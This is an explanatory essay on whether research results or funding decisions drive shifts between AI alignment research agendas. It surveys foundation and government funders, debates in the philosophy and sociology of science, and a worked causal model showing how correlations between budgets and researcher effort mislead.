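# How evidence and funding are entangled when alignment research agendas change

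## What is a research agenda shift, and who decides what gets worked on?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a grant announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the goal as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. This is difficult partly because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, and researchers cannot experiment on systems that don't exist yet.

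Researchers divide this problem into research agendas, each a set of problems and methods to which a group commits staff, money and computing over several years. In the interpretability agenda, researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing by looking at its internal activity. One well-known tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is meant to split that activity into separate, readable features. In the AI control agenda, researchers assume that a model might be working against its operators and look for ways to monitor and constrain it that would work even if it were.

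An agenda shift is a lasting change in how much effort a group or a whole field gives to an agenda. If a laboratory moves half of its interpretability researchers to control work and leaves them there, that is a shift, even if nobody announces it. A new mission statement doesn't count as a shift if the same people keep doing the same work. Small detours don't count either, and they are common. In *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists and found that projects often changed direction between the grant and the publication. Some changed because an experiment had failed or turned up something unexpected, and others because an institution needed people elsewhere, as when malaria researchers had to move to COVID.

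When an agenda grows or loses support, as when the British research agency ARIA cancelled a funding call, observers tend to ask whether evidence or money caused the change. An evidential update is a change in someone's belief about an agenda's promise because of a result, a review or an event. A funding response is a change in resources that a funder makes after its own evidential update. A funder is whoever decides on resources, whether a foundation, a government agency, an investor or a laboratory's own management. A research director who reassigns ten engineers is a funder in this sense, even though no grant is involved.

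### Who pays for alignment research

The largest foundation in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its founding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put the foundation's giving across all causes in 2025 at just over $1 billion. The AI figures cover more than alignment, so they are an upper limit on the foundation's funding for alignment research.

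Few people make these decisions. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI. Some research groups draw on more funders. The nonprofit FAR.AI reported securing over $30 million in commitments from several funders during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026), but Coefficient Giving was one of them.

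Government programmes are smaller. UK AISI's Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with over £15 million and grew to £27 million, which went to 60 projects in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It is not purely a government programme, because companies also pay into it. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back it, along with foundations and a few venture investors.

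Investors have a larger effect through the value of the AI companies. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) reported that Anthropic had pledged 5% of the company to a fund for the public good, that its seven founders had promised 80% of their fortunes to charity, and that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds about a quarter of OpenAI. It is very unclear how much of this money will reach alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation has made "AI Resilience" one of its first three programmes, and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined its board in September 2026. Yet the foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* is for the first grantmaker in the programme that would pay for alignment research. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of the wealth of the established donors, including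 Moskovitz, also depends on AI. If he is right, a fall in share prices could shrink alignment research even if nobody changed their mind about it.

The laboratories also fund their own alignment teams, and that spending is the hardest to estimate. OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it invests "heavily" in such work, but the figure it gives, $7.5 million, is for its gift to the Alignment Project. Some laboratories give outsiders computing rather than cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, offers up to $50,000 in credits for research on models whose weights are public. A laboratory's managers control salaries, computing and access to unreleased models, so they can start or stop an agenda without asking anyone outside.

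### What kind of evidence moves an agenda

A company usually stops developing a drug that fails its trial. Alignment research has few comparable tests that an agenda's supporters and critics have agreed on in advance. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research, asked applicants to build benchmarks for interpretability because the field lacked standard challenges for comparing methods. It also observed that real-world uses of interpretability had been limited, and that researchers had found few cases where it beat "black-box" methods, which look only at a model's inputs and outputs.

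Findings like these bear on the pursuit-worthiness of interpretability without refuting the agenda itself. Pursuit-worthiness is how far an agenda deserves further work, given its chance of success, value, cost and the alternatives. An agenda can be worth pursuing even if its central claim is probably false, and a claim that is probably true doesn't guarantee that the agenda is a good use of money.

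Suppose an agenda has a 20% chance of producing a reliable detector of deception in AI models, at a cost of $10 million. A rival agenda has a 10% chance of producing an equally good detector at the same cost. Each million dollars buys 2 percentage points of success from the first agenda and 1 from the rival, so the first should get the next grant. Then a study finds that a much simpler method does as well as the first agenda's tool on several tasks, and reviewers lower its chance to 5%. The next grant should now go to the rival, because a million dollars buys only half a point from the first agenda, even though nobody has shown that its detector is impossible. If cheaper computing later cuts the first agenda's cost to $2 million, each million will buy 2.5 points and the agenda will move ahead again, without any new evidence about whether its claims are true.

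Something like that last step seems to have happened to theoretical alignment research. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the nonprofit Resolution argues that the most advanced AI models can now make nontrivial progress on theory, and that it is therefore time to automate such work. This evidence about tools makes a theoretical agenda more worth pursuing, but it doesn't confirm any of the agenda's theorems. Resolution also complicates the arithmetic above by counting finding out why alignment is hard among the possible products of its grant, since an agenda that fails can still be worth its cost if the failure is informative.

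Funders rarely calculate any of this precisely. To compare whole causes, Coefficient Giving uses three criteria: importance, neglectedness (how little money a cause already attracts) and tractability (how much further progress money can buy). Where the final goal is too hard to measure, it relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and rankings. The 2025 call, for example, listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites and three as areas with a high bar. One of the three was new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Open Philanthropy thought there was a serious possibility that no existing approach would be enough for such systems, but it still discouraged applicants who had other options from applying in that area. It also warned that the list leaned towards topics its evaluators already knew, so a low place on the list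 partly reflected their familiarity with an area as well as their judgement of the research.

### From a result to published work

A result changes what a field publishes through a chain of decisions. Someone reviews the result and judges what it means for an agenda. A funder then sets a budget for staff and computing, and eventually the staff publish. These steps can overlap, because part of a budget may depend on hiring. Of Resolution's $160 million, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs.

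The speed of funding decisions varies a great deal. The Alignment Project opened for applications on 30 July 2025, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. Staff assessed more than 800 applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, then invited 101 full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed those, and UK AISI announced 60 grants on 20 February 2026, almost seven months after opening. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from its first conversation with Resolution to confirm a grant, and 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for him to set up an institute that draws mathematicians into AI safety.

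Outsiders have the clearest view of the result that starts this chain, if someone publishes it, and of the papers that come at the end. Review is mostly hidden. UK AISI published its criteria and the number of proposals at each stage, but not the reasons for choosing some proposals over others. Budgets are partly public. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an overview of funders, relied on Coefficient Giving's public grants, and its author did not know the total of the nonpublic ones. Some hiring is visible through job advertisements and announcements. Inside a laboratory, all of the middle steps can happen in a few meetings, and the first public sign of a shift may be a paper that appears long after the decision, or that papers stop appearing.

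The visible steps can also mislead. A member of Coefficient Giving's staff explains in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the foundation closed a call for proposals because it needed the staff running it for strategy and headhunting, though it would have preferred to do both. Someone tracking open calls could easily have mistaken the closure for a judgment on the research. The reason for a change to the Alignment Project is less clear. In February 2026 UK AISI expected to open a second round that summer, but on its web page *The Alignment Project*, written after the first awards, it called a similar programme in 2026 unlikely and gave no reason. Several members of the institute's alignment team, which had run the project, left for Resolution. The change of plan may have had something to do with their departure, a budget decision or a new view of which research to fund,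 but the public record does not show which.

### One shift, two descriptions

Even if we knew every step that led to a shift in a research agenda, we could accurately describe the shift in more than one way. Theoretical alignment research at Resolution, for example, has grown. One description is that the results changed, because AI models became good enough to help with theory and a slow agenda began to look feasible. Another is that the funding changed, because Coefficient Giving committed $160 million. Resolution cites both the models' new abilities and the growth in available money as reasons for being more ambitious now.

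Evidence also influenced the funding, because the $160 million came partly from a change in belief. The head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving attributes the urgency of its expansion partly to rapid progress in AI, which has led many experts, and the grantmaker, to expect transformative systems sooner. The foundation also expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready to use them. Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations compete, but a historian could accurately describe this grant by writing either "the results changed" or "the funding changed".

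## Are evidence and money rival explanations of a shift?

Philosophers and sociologists of science have argued since the 1970s about whether good reasons and social causes compete to explain what scientists believe. A social cause is anything in a scientist's dealings with other people that affects her beliefs, such as her training, loyalties or source of income. A grant is a social cause, while a published result gives her a reason. If reasons and social causes compete, a historian who shows that a foundation's money moved researchers to a new agenda has also shown that evidence did not move them.

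According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, earlier sociologists such as Karl Mannheim and Robert Merton exempted natural science from the social influences they saw behind other beliefs. David Bloor and Barry Barnes, two sociologists at Edinburgh, wanted to end this exemption, while the American philosopher Larry Laudan wanted to keep much of it.

### Laudan's arationality principle

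In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan proposed that sociologists should explain a belief by social causes only where good reasons can't explain it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To explain a belief is to find out what led someone to hold it.
2. Some people hold a belief because they have good reasons for it.
3. Their reasons already explain the belief, so a social cause would add nothing.
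4. Sociologists should therefore look for social causes only where good reasons were missing or did no work.

A chemist may believe that water contains hydrogen because she has split some and collected the gas. We can explain that belief without knowing who employs her. But if she insisted, against her own measurements, that her employer's solvent was harmless, the obvious place to look for an explanation would be her employer. Laudan meant the principle as a rule about where to look, and he didn't deny that a reasonable belief could also have social causes.

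The main objection is that reasons rarely settle a question by themselves. Laudan later reported that Bloor and the philosopher Mary Hesse had argued this from underdetermination, the idea that the same evidence can fit more than one theory. They claimed that if evidence and method don't rule out either of two theories, something social must explain why scientists chose one of them. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, gives the example of a thread that should break under more than one pound but holds two. A physicist could give up her rule about when threads break, or she could suppose that a hidden magnet is holding the weight up, that damp has strengthened the thread, or that the scales were wrong.

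Lakatos accepted that someone with enough imagination can always rescue a theory, but he denied that every rescue is equally rational. A good rescue successfully predicts something new. If the physicist blames a magnet, she can predict that the thread will snap once she finds and removes it. A defender of Laudan can give the same reply, which works well where scientists can run the next test cheaply. It works less well for a young research agenda, where informed people can reasonably disagree about what to do next from the same few results.

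The third step also has a problem. *Truth, rationality and the sociology of science* (1984) argues that Laudan's case for the principle is unsound and that the principle has absurd consequences. Even when a scientist has excellent reasons for a belief, a social cause may also help explain it. Our chemist believes what she does because of her measurement, but she could make that measurement only because a foundation bought her the instrument. She would not have formed the belief if either the grant or the measurement had been missing, so the two are not rival explanations of it.

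### Bloor's symmetry principle

Bloor wanted historians to explain both sides of a scientific controversy in the same way. He wrote in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), quoted in the course slides *Strong Programme*, that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs". His aim was a general science of belief, which has to look for causes. People got both true and false beliefs from teachers, instruments, experience and the interests of their group, and neither side could look up the truth in advance. A historian who explains the winners' beliefs by the facts and the losers' by their politics is therefore applying a different method to each side.

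Laudan objected that this lumps together two different processes. One person forms a belief by weighing reasons, while another picks it up without reflection, and it would be odd if one kind of explanation suited both. But Bloor asked for the same *kinds* of cause on both sides, and reasons can be one of those kinds. A historian may still write that Galileo believed in mountains on the moon because of what he saw through his telescope, provided she looks just as hard for the evidence that moved his opponents. Bloor also treated good reasons as social, but historians can follow his symmetry rule without accepting that.

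### When the funder has good reasons

Suppose a foundation pays ten researchers to build a tool for reading a neural network's internal activity. Then a careful study finds that a cheaper method works as well. The foundation's reviewers read the study, judge the tool less promising, and let the grant lapse. Eight of the ten researchers then take jobs working on another agenda.

If we apply Laudan's principle only to the researchers, it allows a sociological explanation, because most of them left because their salaries ended, and good reasons about the tool don't explain that. A sociologist would trace the lost salaries to the lapsed grant. But to explain why the grant lapsed, she has to explain what the reviewers believed, and by Laudan's own rule the study explains that. The social cause therefore includes the rational one, since a full explanation of the lost grant has to mention the study's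 result and how the reviewers interpreted it.

A historian who followed Bloor would read the same documents. Whether the tool later proved useless or excellent, she would ask what the reviewers had read, whom they trusted and what their foundation stood to gain. The reviewers did the same thing in both cases, so she couldn't explain their decision by the evidence if the tool failed and by the foundation's loss of nerve if it succeeded.

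Agenda shifts are also less contentious than the beliefs Laudan and Bloor argued about. In the first chapter of his book (translated into Russian as Bloor 2002), Bloor complains that sociologists had been too eager to limit themselves to scientific institutions and external factors related to the direction of science. His own bolder claim was about the content of scientists' conclusions. Someone can reject that claim and still think that a budget affects which problems a research group works on.

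### When the origin of a belief matters

A researcher's new view isn't necessarily wrong because she changed her mind after receiving a grant. Assuming that it must be is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true purely by where it came from. A chemist who took up a problem for the money can still get the right answer, and other chemists can check her data.

Having a social cause doesn't make a belief false or unfounded, and Bloor's defenders need this point too. Some philosophers dismissed the sociologists' claims as self-refuting, since if all beliefs have social causes, so does the belief in symmetry. Bloor accepted that his explanations should apply to sociology itself, but that would refute them only if a social cause discredited a belief.

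The origin of a belief matters when we can't check the claim and have to rely on the person making it. Suppose an engineer recommends a safety tool to a colleague who gives it a 50% chance of working. If she would recommend a working tool 90% of the time and a useless one 30% of the time, her recommendation should raise his estimate to 75%. If her employer sells the tool and she would recommend it 90% of the time whether or not it works, his estimate should stay at 50%. Her employer's interest is a reason to disregard her recommendation, but it isn't evidence that the tool doesn't work.

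Lakatos thought that the history of an idea could matter to its justification even when everyone can check the evidence. The orthodox view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, was that an idea's origin has nothing to do with its justification. Lakatos's reason for disagreeing was that a clever theorist can adjust almost any theory to fit known facts. The followers of Copernicus predicted the phases of Venus, while the followers of Tycho Brahe explained them only afterwards, and Lakatos counted this in the Copernicans' favour. He later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's refinement that a known fact can also support a theory if nobody designed the theory to explain it. On this basis, Einstein's general relativity gets credit for explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. By the same reasoning, researchers who predicted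 a result deserve more credit for it than researchers who rewrote their agenda to fit it.

### Should foundations refuse money to failing programmes?

Lakatos also made funding part of scientific judgment. He judged research programmes, each a series of theories around a core that its supporters refuse to give up. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they predict nothing new or their predictions keep failing. Lakatos wrote that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as she doesn't deny its poor record, but that she will mostly have to pursue it in private. He said journal editors should refuse her papers, and "research foundations, too, should refuse money".

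On Lakatos's view, a foundation that ends a grant because a programme is degenerating does much the same job as a journal editor. He also recognised that some shifts have causes outside scientific judgment. For example, he thought no theory of rationality could explain the disappearance of Mendelian genetics in Soviet Russia in the 1950s. Powerful institutions can end a line of research in either case, but the foundation has a good scientific reason for its decision.

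In an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend had already pointed out that a programme which seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance. Lakatos's standard therefore gives no grounds for abandoning a programme unless the standard includes a time limit, and Feyerabend thought that without one it was only a "verbal ornament". But any limit is open to his question, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

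Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with advising people what to do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean that Lakatos wasn't advising grant agencies either. That reading is hard to reconcile with his remark about research foundations, which comes just after the reply. In a footnote he conceded that such decisions can be controversial, require common sense and must be open to appeal, which softens the advice without withdrawing it. The encyclopedia considers Feyerabend's dilemma unsolved.

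The danger he described is real. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos, argued that the research programme that explained group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating, at least compared with its rival, which explained them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had, which heredity couldn't explain. A foundation that had acted on Urbach's argument would have stopped funding the environmental programme, which later took the lead.

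Feyerabend's objection succeeds against a universal rule about when to give up. It is less of a problem for a foundation, which has to set time limits anyway because every grant ends and money that stays with one programme can't go to another. The foundation therefore has to judge whether a programme is worth pursuing, given its costs and the alternatives as well as its record, and it can reverse that judgment if the programme recovers. It could also keep paying two or three people to work on an agenda it has otherwise stopped funding, as a cheap hedge against having been wrong.

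### Did military money distort American physics?

Historians have had a similar argument about the Cold War. In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Paul Forman argued that military money had drawn American physicists away from fundamental questions and towards devices and techniques that the armed forces could use. Part of his evidence was financial. Kaiser (2020), in the MIT lecture *Cold War Classroom*, cites Forman's figures of 96% in 1949 and 98% in 1954 for the military's share of academic physics research funding. The rest of his evidence came from the history of particular fields, above all quantum electronics, which produced the maser and the laser.

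Daniel Kevles disputed in 1990 that this was a distortion. His *Cold war and hot physics* gives much the same account of the money as Forman does. By the late 1940s the American government was spending about $1 billion a year on research and development, mainly through the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Korean War pushed the figure permanently higher. But Kevles writes that physics "flourished" under this patronage and became more diverse. As evidence, he cites the growth of high-energy particle physics alongside fields with obvious military uses, such as microelectronics. He also describes how civilian scientists advised the government on military technology and gained access to the White House in 1951 through a new Science Advisory Committee, which means that some scientists helped decide what their funder wanted.

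Forman's percentages show how much physicists depended on the military, but not what they would have studied with other money. Anyone who claims that military funding distorted physics needs that comparison, as well as some view of what physicists ought to have studied. Kevles's evidence has a similar gap, because several fields can flourish while a more valuable one gets no funding.

*Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) tested part of the distortion thesis on fields that its supporters often cited. The papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics show that the people who worked on military devices also pursued foundational questions. For Marlan Scully, one of these physicists, each kind of work helped with the other. This counts against the idea that time spent on lasers was always time lost to fundamental physics. It is weaker evidence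 about American physics as a whole, since the essay concentrates on one man who did a great deal of foundational work.

Forman and Kevles both thought that money had changed what physicists did, but they disagreed about whether the change was a bad one, a distortion. More figures on military spending wouldn't settle that, because the two could agree on almost every fact about who paid for what and still disagree.

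### Which contrasts survive

In the original story, the foundation stopped paying for the interpretability tool because its reviewers read a careful study and drew a reasonable conclusion. They might instead have misread the study, taking a finding about one small model for a finding about all models. Or the foundation might have lost a third of its endowment in a stock market crash and cancelled its newest grants without looking at the research. In every version the researchers leave because the money stops, so an observer who asks whether evidence or money caused the shift will probably answer "money" every time. If the researchers had misread the study and left a fully funded project, the same observer would answer "evidence", although the researchers' judgment would have been no better than that of the reviewers who misread it.

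It is more useful to ask whether anyone's change of mind about the agenda was justified. The careful reviewers were justified, but the careless reviewers and researchers were not, whether or not a budget was involved. After the crash, nobody had changed their mind about the tool's promise, so there was no change of mind to assess, though cancelling new grants may have been a sensible response to having less money.

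Evidence and money are rival explanations only in the crash version, where the budget changed for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was. Even then, they may both be part of the explanation. If the foundation chooses which grants to cancel by comparing their recent results, the crash explains why it made cuts, but evidence explains why this agenda lost its money while another kept it.

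## Why does money moving with research not show which caused which?

Suppose an analyst records how much money went into each alignment agenda over the past ten years and how many researchers worked on it. The agendas with the most money also have the most researchers, and when an agenda's budget shrinks, researchers leave. We would expect this pattern if funding determined what researchers work on, but also if funders and researchers read the same papers and both moved towards whatever looked promising.

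This problem is called endogeneity, and it arises when researchers' choices, or something else that affects those choices, also affect the money. If a foundation awarded grants by tossing a coin, the agendas that won would on average be as promising as the ones that lost, and any large difference in their later staffing would probably be due to the grants. Real foundations try to pick the most promising agendas, which more researchers would probably have joined anyway, and the better they pick, the harder it is to tell how much the grants affected staffing.

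Economists who study medical research have the same difficulty. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) examines whether grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lead drug companies to produce more patents. The NIH may fund areas where scientific opportunities are growing or a disease is becoming more common. Companies have good reasons to look for drugs in the same areas, so grants and patents could rise together even if the grants had no effect on patenting.

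The problem is at least a century old. In 1914 the economist Henry Moore found that the price of pig iron rose when the quantity sold rose, and he presented this as a law of demand. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) describes how Wright, another economist, replied a year later that rainfall affected business conditions, and that manufacturers wanted more iron in good times, which raised both its price and the quantity sold. Moore had therefore found something closer to a law of supply. Wright pointed out that if iron producers quadrupled their output because they expected prices to rise in proportion, they would find Moore's prediction wrong.

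Angrist and Krueger explain in *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification* that observed prices and quantities are points on both the supply curve and the demand curve. An agenda's budget and staff similarly reflect both what funders will pay for and what researchers want to work on. A foundation that doubled an agenda's budget because well-funded agendas have many researchers might therefore attract fewer researchers than it expected.

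### Four ways for money and researchers to move together

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two events happen together more often than chance would predict, then one causes the other or they have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the example of a barometer that falls before a storm. A drop in air pressure causes both. Once we know the pressure has dropped, reading the barometer doesn't help us predict the storm, and a broken barometer wouldn't make the storm less likely. Philosophers dispute whether the principle holds everywhere, particularly in quantum physics, but it is a good starting point for thinking about grants.

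If we also separate budgets that change because of a research result from those that change for other reasons, there are four patterns.

| What happens | Would researchers have moved if the budget had stayed the same? | Would they have moved without the result? |
|---|---|---|
| A result moves funders and researchers separately | Yes | No |
| A result moves funders, and the change in money moves researchers | No | No |
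| Funders move for other reasons, and researchers follow the money | No | Yes |
| Researchers move first, and funders follow them | Yes | Depends on why they moved |

The foundation that dropped the interpretability tool made its researchers leave by ending their funding, whether its reason was a study or a stock market crash. But the budget and the number of researchers would also have fallen if the researchers had read the study themselves and left for other projects while the foundation was cutting the budget. Both would also have fallen if the researchers had left because they found AI control more interesting, and the foundation had then cut the budget because it received fewer good applications. A real shift can easily combine several of these causes.

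Knowing which pattern is usual doesn't settle what happened in a particular case. Reichenbach imagined a theatre troupe whose two leading actors eat together. On 10% of nights their food is tainted, and each has an 80% chance of falling ill. On other nights, each has a 10% chance. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with the 2.9% we would expect if their illnesses were unrelated. Yet on about 12% of the nights when both are ill, the food was fine. Similarly, even if results usually influence both funders and researchers, a historian still has to check whether a result did so in the case she is studying.

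Comparing funded researchers with similar unfunded ones helps, but it leaves some of these possibilities open. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) compared grant-winning energy scientists with matched scientists. After the grants, the winners' publications moved closer to the grant topic than the matched scientists' publications did, which is evidence that the money changed what the winners worked on. However, a scientist who already plans to move into clean energy is more likely to apply for a clean energy grant, and matching can't correct for plans that aren't in the data.

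### A model with numbers

We can see how misleading the figures can be by inventing a world in which we know exactly what causes what. Suppose there are many agendas, and let M be an agenda's yearly budget in millions of dollars, A the effort it receives in tens of researchers, and E the strength of the evidence in its favour. We measure all three as differences from the average agenda, so M = 1 means a budget $1 million above average. Funders respond to the evidence, but they also have other reasons for spending, such as a donor's tastes or the state of the stock market. We'll call all of those other reasons v:

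M = E + v

Researchers respond to both money and evidence:

A = 0.5M + 0.5E

An extra $1 million brings in five researchers. An extra unit of evidence brings in ten. Five join because the evidence persuades them directly, and another five join because it persuades funders to add $1 million.

Suppose also that E and v are independent and that each has a variance of 1. Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread around its average. If we replace M in the equation for effort with E + v, we get:

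A = E + 0.5v

Halving a quantity divides its variance by four, so the variance of effort is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Evidence accounts for 1 of this 1.25, or 80%, and the funders' other reasons account for the remaining 20%.

Suppose our analyst can see budgets and staff numbers but not the evidence. She draws the straight line that best predicts effort from money. Its slope is the covariance of the two, which measures how much they vary together, divided by the variance of money. The covariance is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the variance of money is 2, so the slope is 0.75. She would conclude that an extra $1 million brings in 7.5 researchers, when it actually brings in five. If a foundation relied on her estimate and added $10 million without any new evidence, it would expect 75 more researchers and get 50.

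Her line also fits very well. The share of the variance in effort that money "explains" is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, or 2.25 / (2 × 1.25) = 90%. If she predicts effort from budgets, her average squared error will be a tenth of what she would get by always guessing the average effort. She can use the line for prediction, but she would be wrong to read the 90% as the share of effort that money caused.

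Considered separately, budgets explain 90% of the variance and evidence explains 80%, for a total of 170%. The shares overlap because half of the effect of evidence passes through money, so both calculations include it. Budgets also predict the other half well, since agendas with large budgets tend to have strong evidence.

Shares like these often puzzle people in public health too. Krieger (2017), in *Health equity and the fallacy of treating causes of population health*, criticises researchers for forcing the causes of health to add up to 100%, an error that others had clearly refuted as early as 80 years before. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* uses heart disease to explain why the shares needn't add up to 100%. Smoking, inactivity and a poor diet all act partly through obesity, cholesterol and blood pressure, and some cases result from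 a combination of these causes and count towards each of them.

One division in our model does add up to 100%, with 80% starting with evidence and 20% starting with funders' other reasons. But it doesn't separate evidence from money, because the 80% includes the effect of money that funders spent in response to a result.

### What to hold constant

Analysts usually address endogeneity by controlling for a third factor, which means comparing cases where that factor is the same. Whether this helps depends on what they want to know.

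The analyst will overestimate the effect of money if she leaves out evidence, because evidence is a common cause, a factor that affects both the amount of money and the number of researchers. In the model, an agenda with an extra $1 million also has, on average, an extra half unit of evidence, which directly persuades 2.5 researchers to join. The analyst adds those 2.5 to the five who joined because of the money and gets 7.5. If she compares agendas with equal evidence, their budgets differ only because of the funders' other reasons, and she correctly gets five.

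Money is a mediator of the effect of evidence, meaning a step through which the evidence acts. Suppose an extra unit of evidence brings in ten researchers, five of them because a funder responded to it. If she compares only agendas with equal budgets, she will exclude those five and find an effect of five instead of ten. Five is the right answer to a narrower question, which is how many researchers would have joined if funders had ignored the result. *Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research* (2021) makes the same point with COVID. If we controlled for low blood oxygen, lung scarring, blood clots and inflammation, the virus would seem to have only a small effect on deaths, because these are the ways it kills people.

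Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, would call evidence a "good control" when an analyst is estimating the effect of money, and money a "bad control" when she is estimating the full effect of evidence. She can't tell from the figures alone which kind of control a variable is. According to *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, common causes and mediators both meet the formal conditions for omitted-variable bias, because each helps to predict the outcome and is correlated with the supposed cause. But an analyst who wants the full effect should control only for the common causes, so she needs to know something about how funders and researchers make decisions before she starts.

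Both mistakes described here exaggerate the influence of money relative to evidence. An analyst who leaves out evidence overestimates the effect of money, and one who holds budgets constant underestimates the effect of evidence. Someone who made both mistakes could conclude that researchers mostly follow funding, even if 80% of the variation in their effort starts with evidence.

### When funders also follow researchers

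So far, researchers in the model have had no influence on funders. In reality, a growing agenda produces more grant applications and more people who can argue for it. Suppose that ten extra researchers attract another $0.5 million, and that researchers also have reasons of their own for choosing an agenda, such as a popular supervisor. We'll call those reasons u and give them a variance of 1 as well:

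M = 0.5A + E + v

A = 0.5M + 0.5E + u

We can think of these circular-looking equations as the end of a series of steps. Suppose ten researchers join an agenda for reasons of their own. Funders add $500,000, which attracts 2.5 more researchers, which leads funders to add another $125,000, and so on. The steps get smaller, and the agenda ends up gaining about 13.3 researchers and $667,000 in total. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* notes that economists can read many models of this type similarly, as the limit of a process over time.

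An extra $1 million still adds five researchers. Suppose our analyst now has perfect data on the evidence and controls for it, as she should. She gets a slope of 0.8, or eight researchers for each extra $1 million, which is further from the true effect than her original estimate in the simpler world.

Among agendas with equal evidence, budgets now differ for two reasons. The first is that some funders had other reasons to spend more. In those cases, each extra $1 million comes with five researchers, all attracted by the money. The second is that some researchers joined for their own reasons and funders followed. In those cases, each extra $1 million comes with 20 researchers, 15 of whom were not attracted by the money. The first reason accounts for four fifths of the remaining variance in budgets and the second for one fifth, so the analyst estimates that each extra $1 million brings 0.8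 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 researchers.

The analyst might check her work by leaving the evidence out again. With these numbers, her estimate of money's effect would still be exactly 0.8, which might persuade her that it was reliable. But when she controls for money, she estimates that evidence has no effect, even though an extra unit of evidence eventually brings in about 13.3 researchers in this example. If two agendas have equal budgets but one has weaker evidence, something else must have helped it raise money, and part of the reason will tend to be that researchers had joined it for their own reasons. Here, those extra researchers exactly cancel out the ones who were put off by the weak evidence. The exact zero is a coincidence of the numbers, but as long as researchers attract money, the analyst will overestimate the effect of money and underestimate the direct effect of evidence.

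No comparison in the data shows the "true" effect of five, but an experiment could. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) describes how Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist, wrote down two equations in 1943 in which each quantity affected the other, and showed that the number in an equation generally differs from the slope in the data. He took the number to describe an experiment in which a government sets one quantity and observes the other. In our model, the experiment would be to fix budgets by decree, regardless of the evidence or what researchers were doing. Each extra $1 million would then bring in five researchers.

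Statisticians and economists were still arguing about this in 1992. The statistician Nanny Wermuth objected that such numbers can't have the meaning economists give them, since they don't match the averages in the data. The economist Arthur Goldberger replied that they describe what would happen if someone set the quantity to a chosen value. Pearl thinks both were right, because the data alone don't show what would happen in that case. To find out, the analyst needs either an assumption about what causes what or a change in funding that has nothing to do with how promising the research is.

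### What the model leaves out

The model has no delays, but real funders and researchers respond at different speeds. Azoulay and colleagues describe the effects of publicly funded research as arriving with "long and variable lags". In alignment, a researcher can start reading about a new agenda the afternoon a paper comes out, while a funder such as the Alignment Project can take months to award grants. If both react to the same paper, it may look as though the funder followed the researchers, so the order of events is useful evidence about cause but doesn't settle it.

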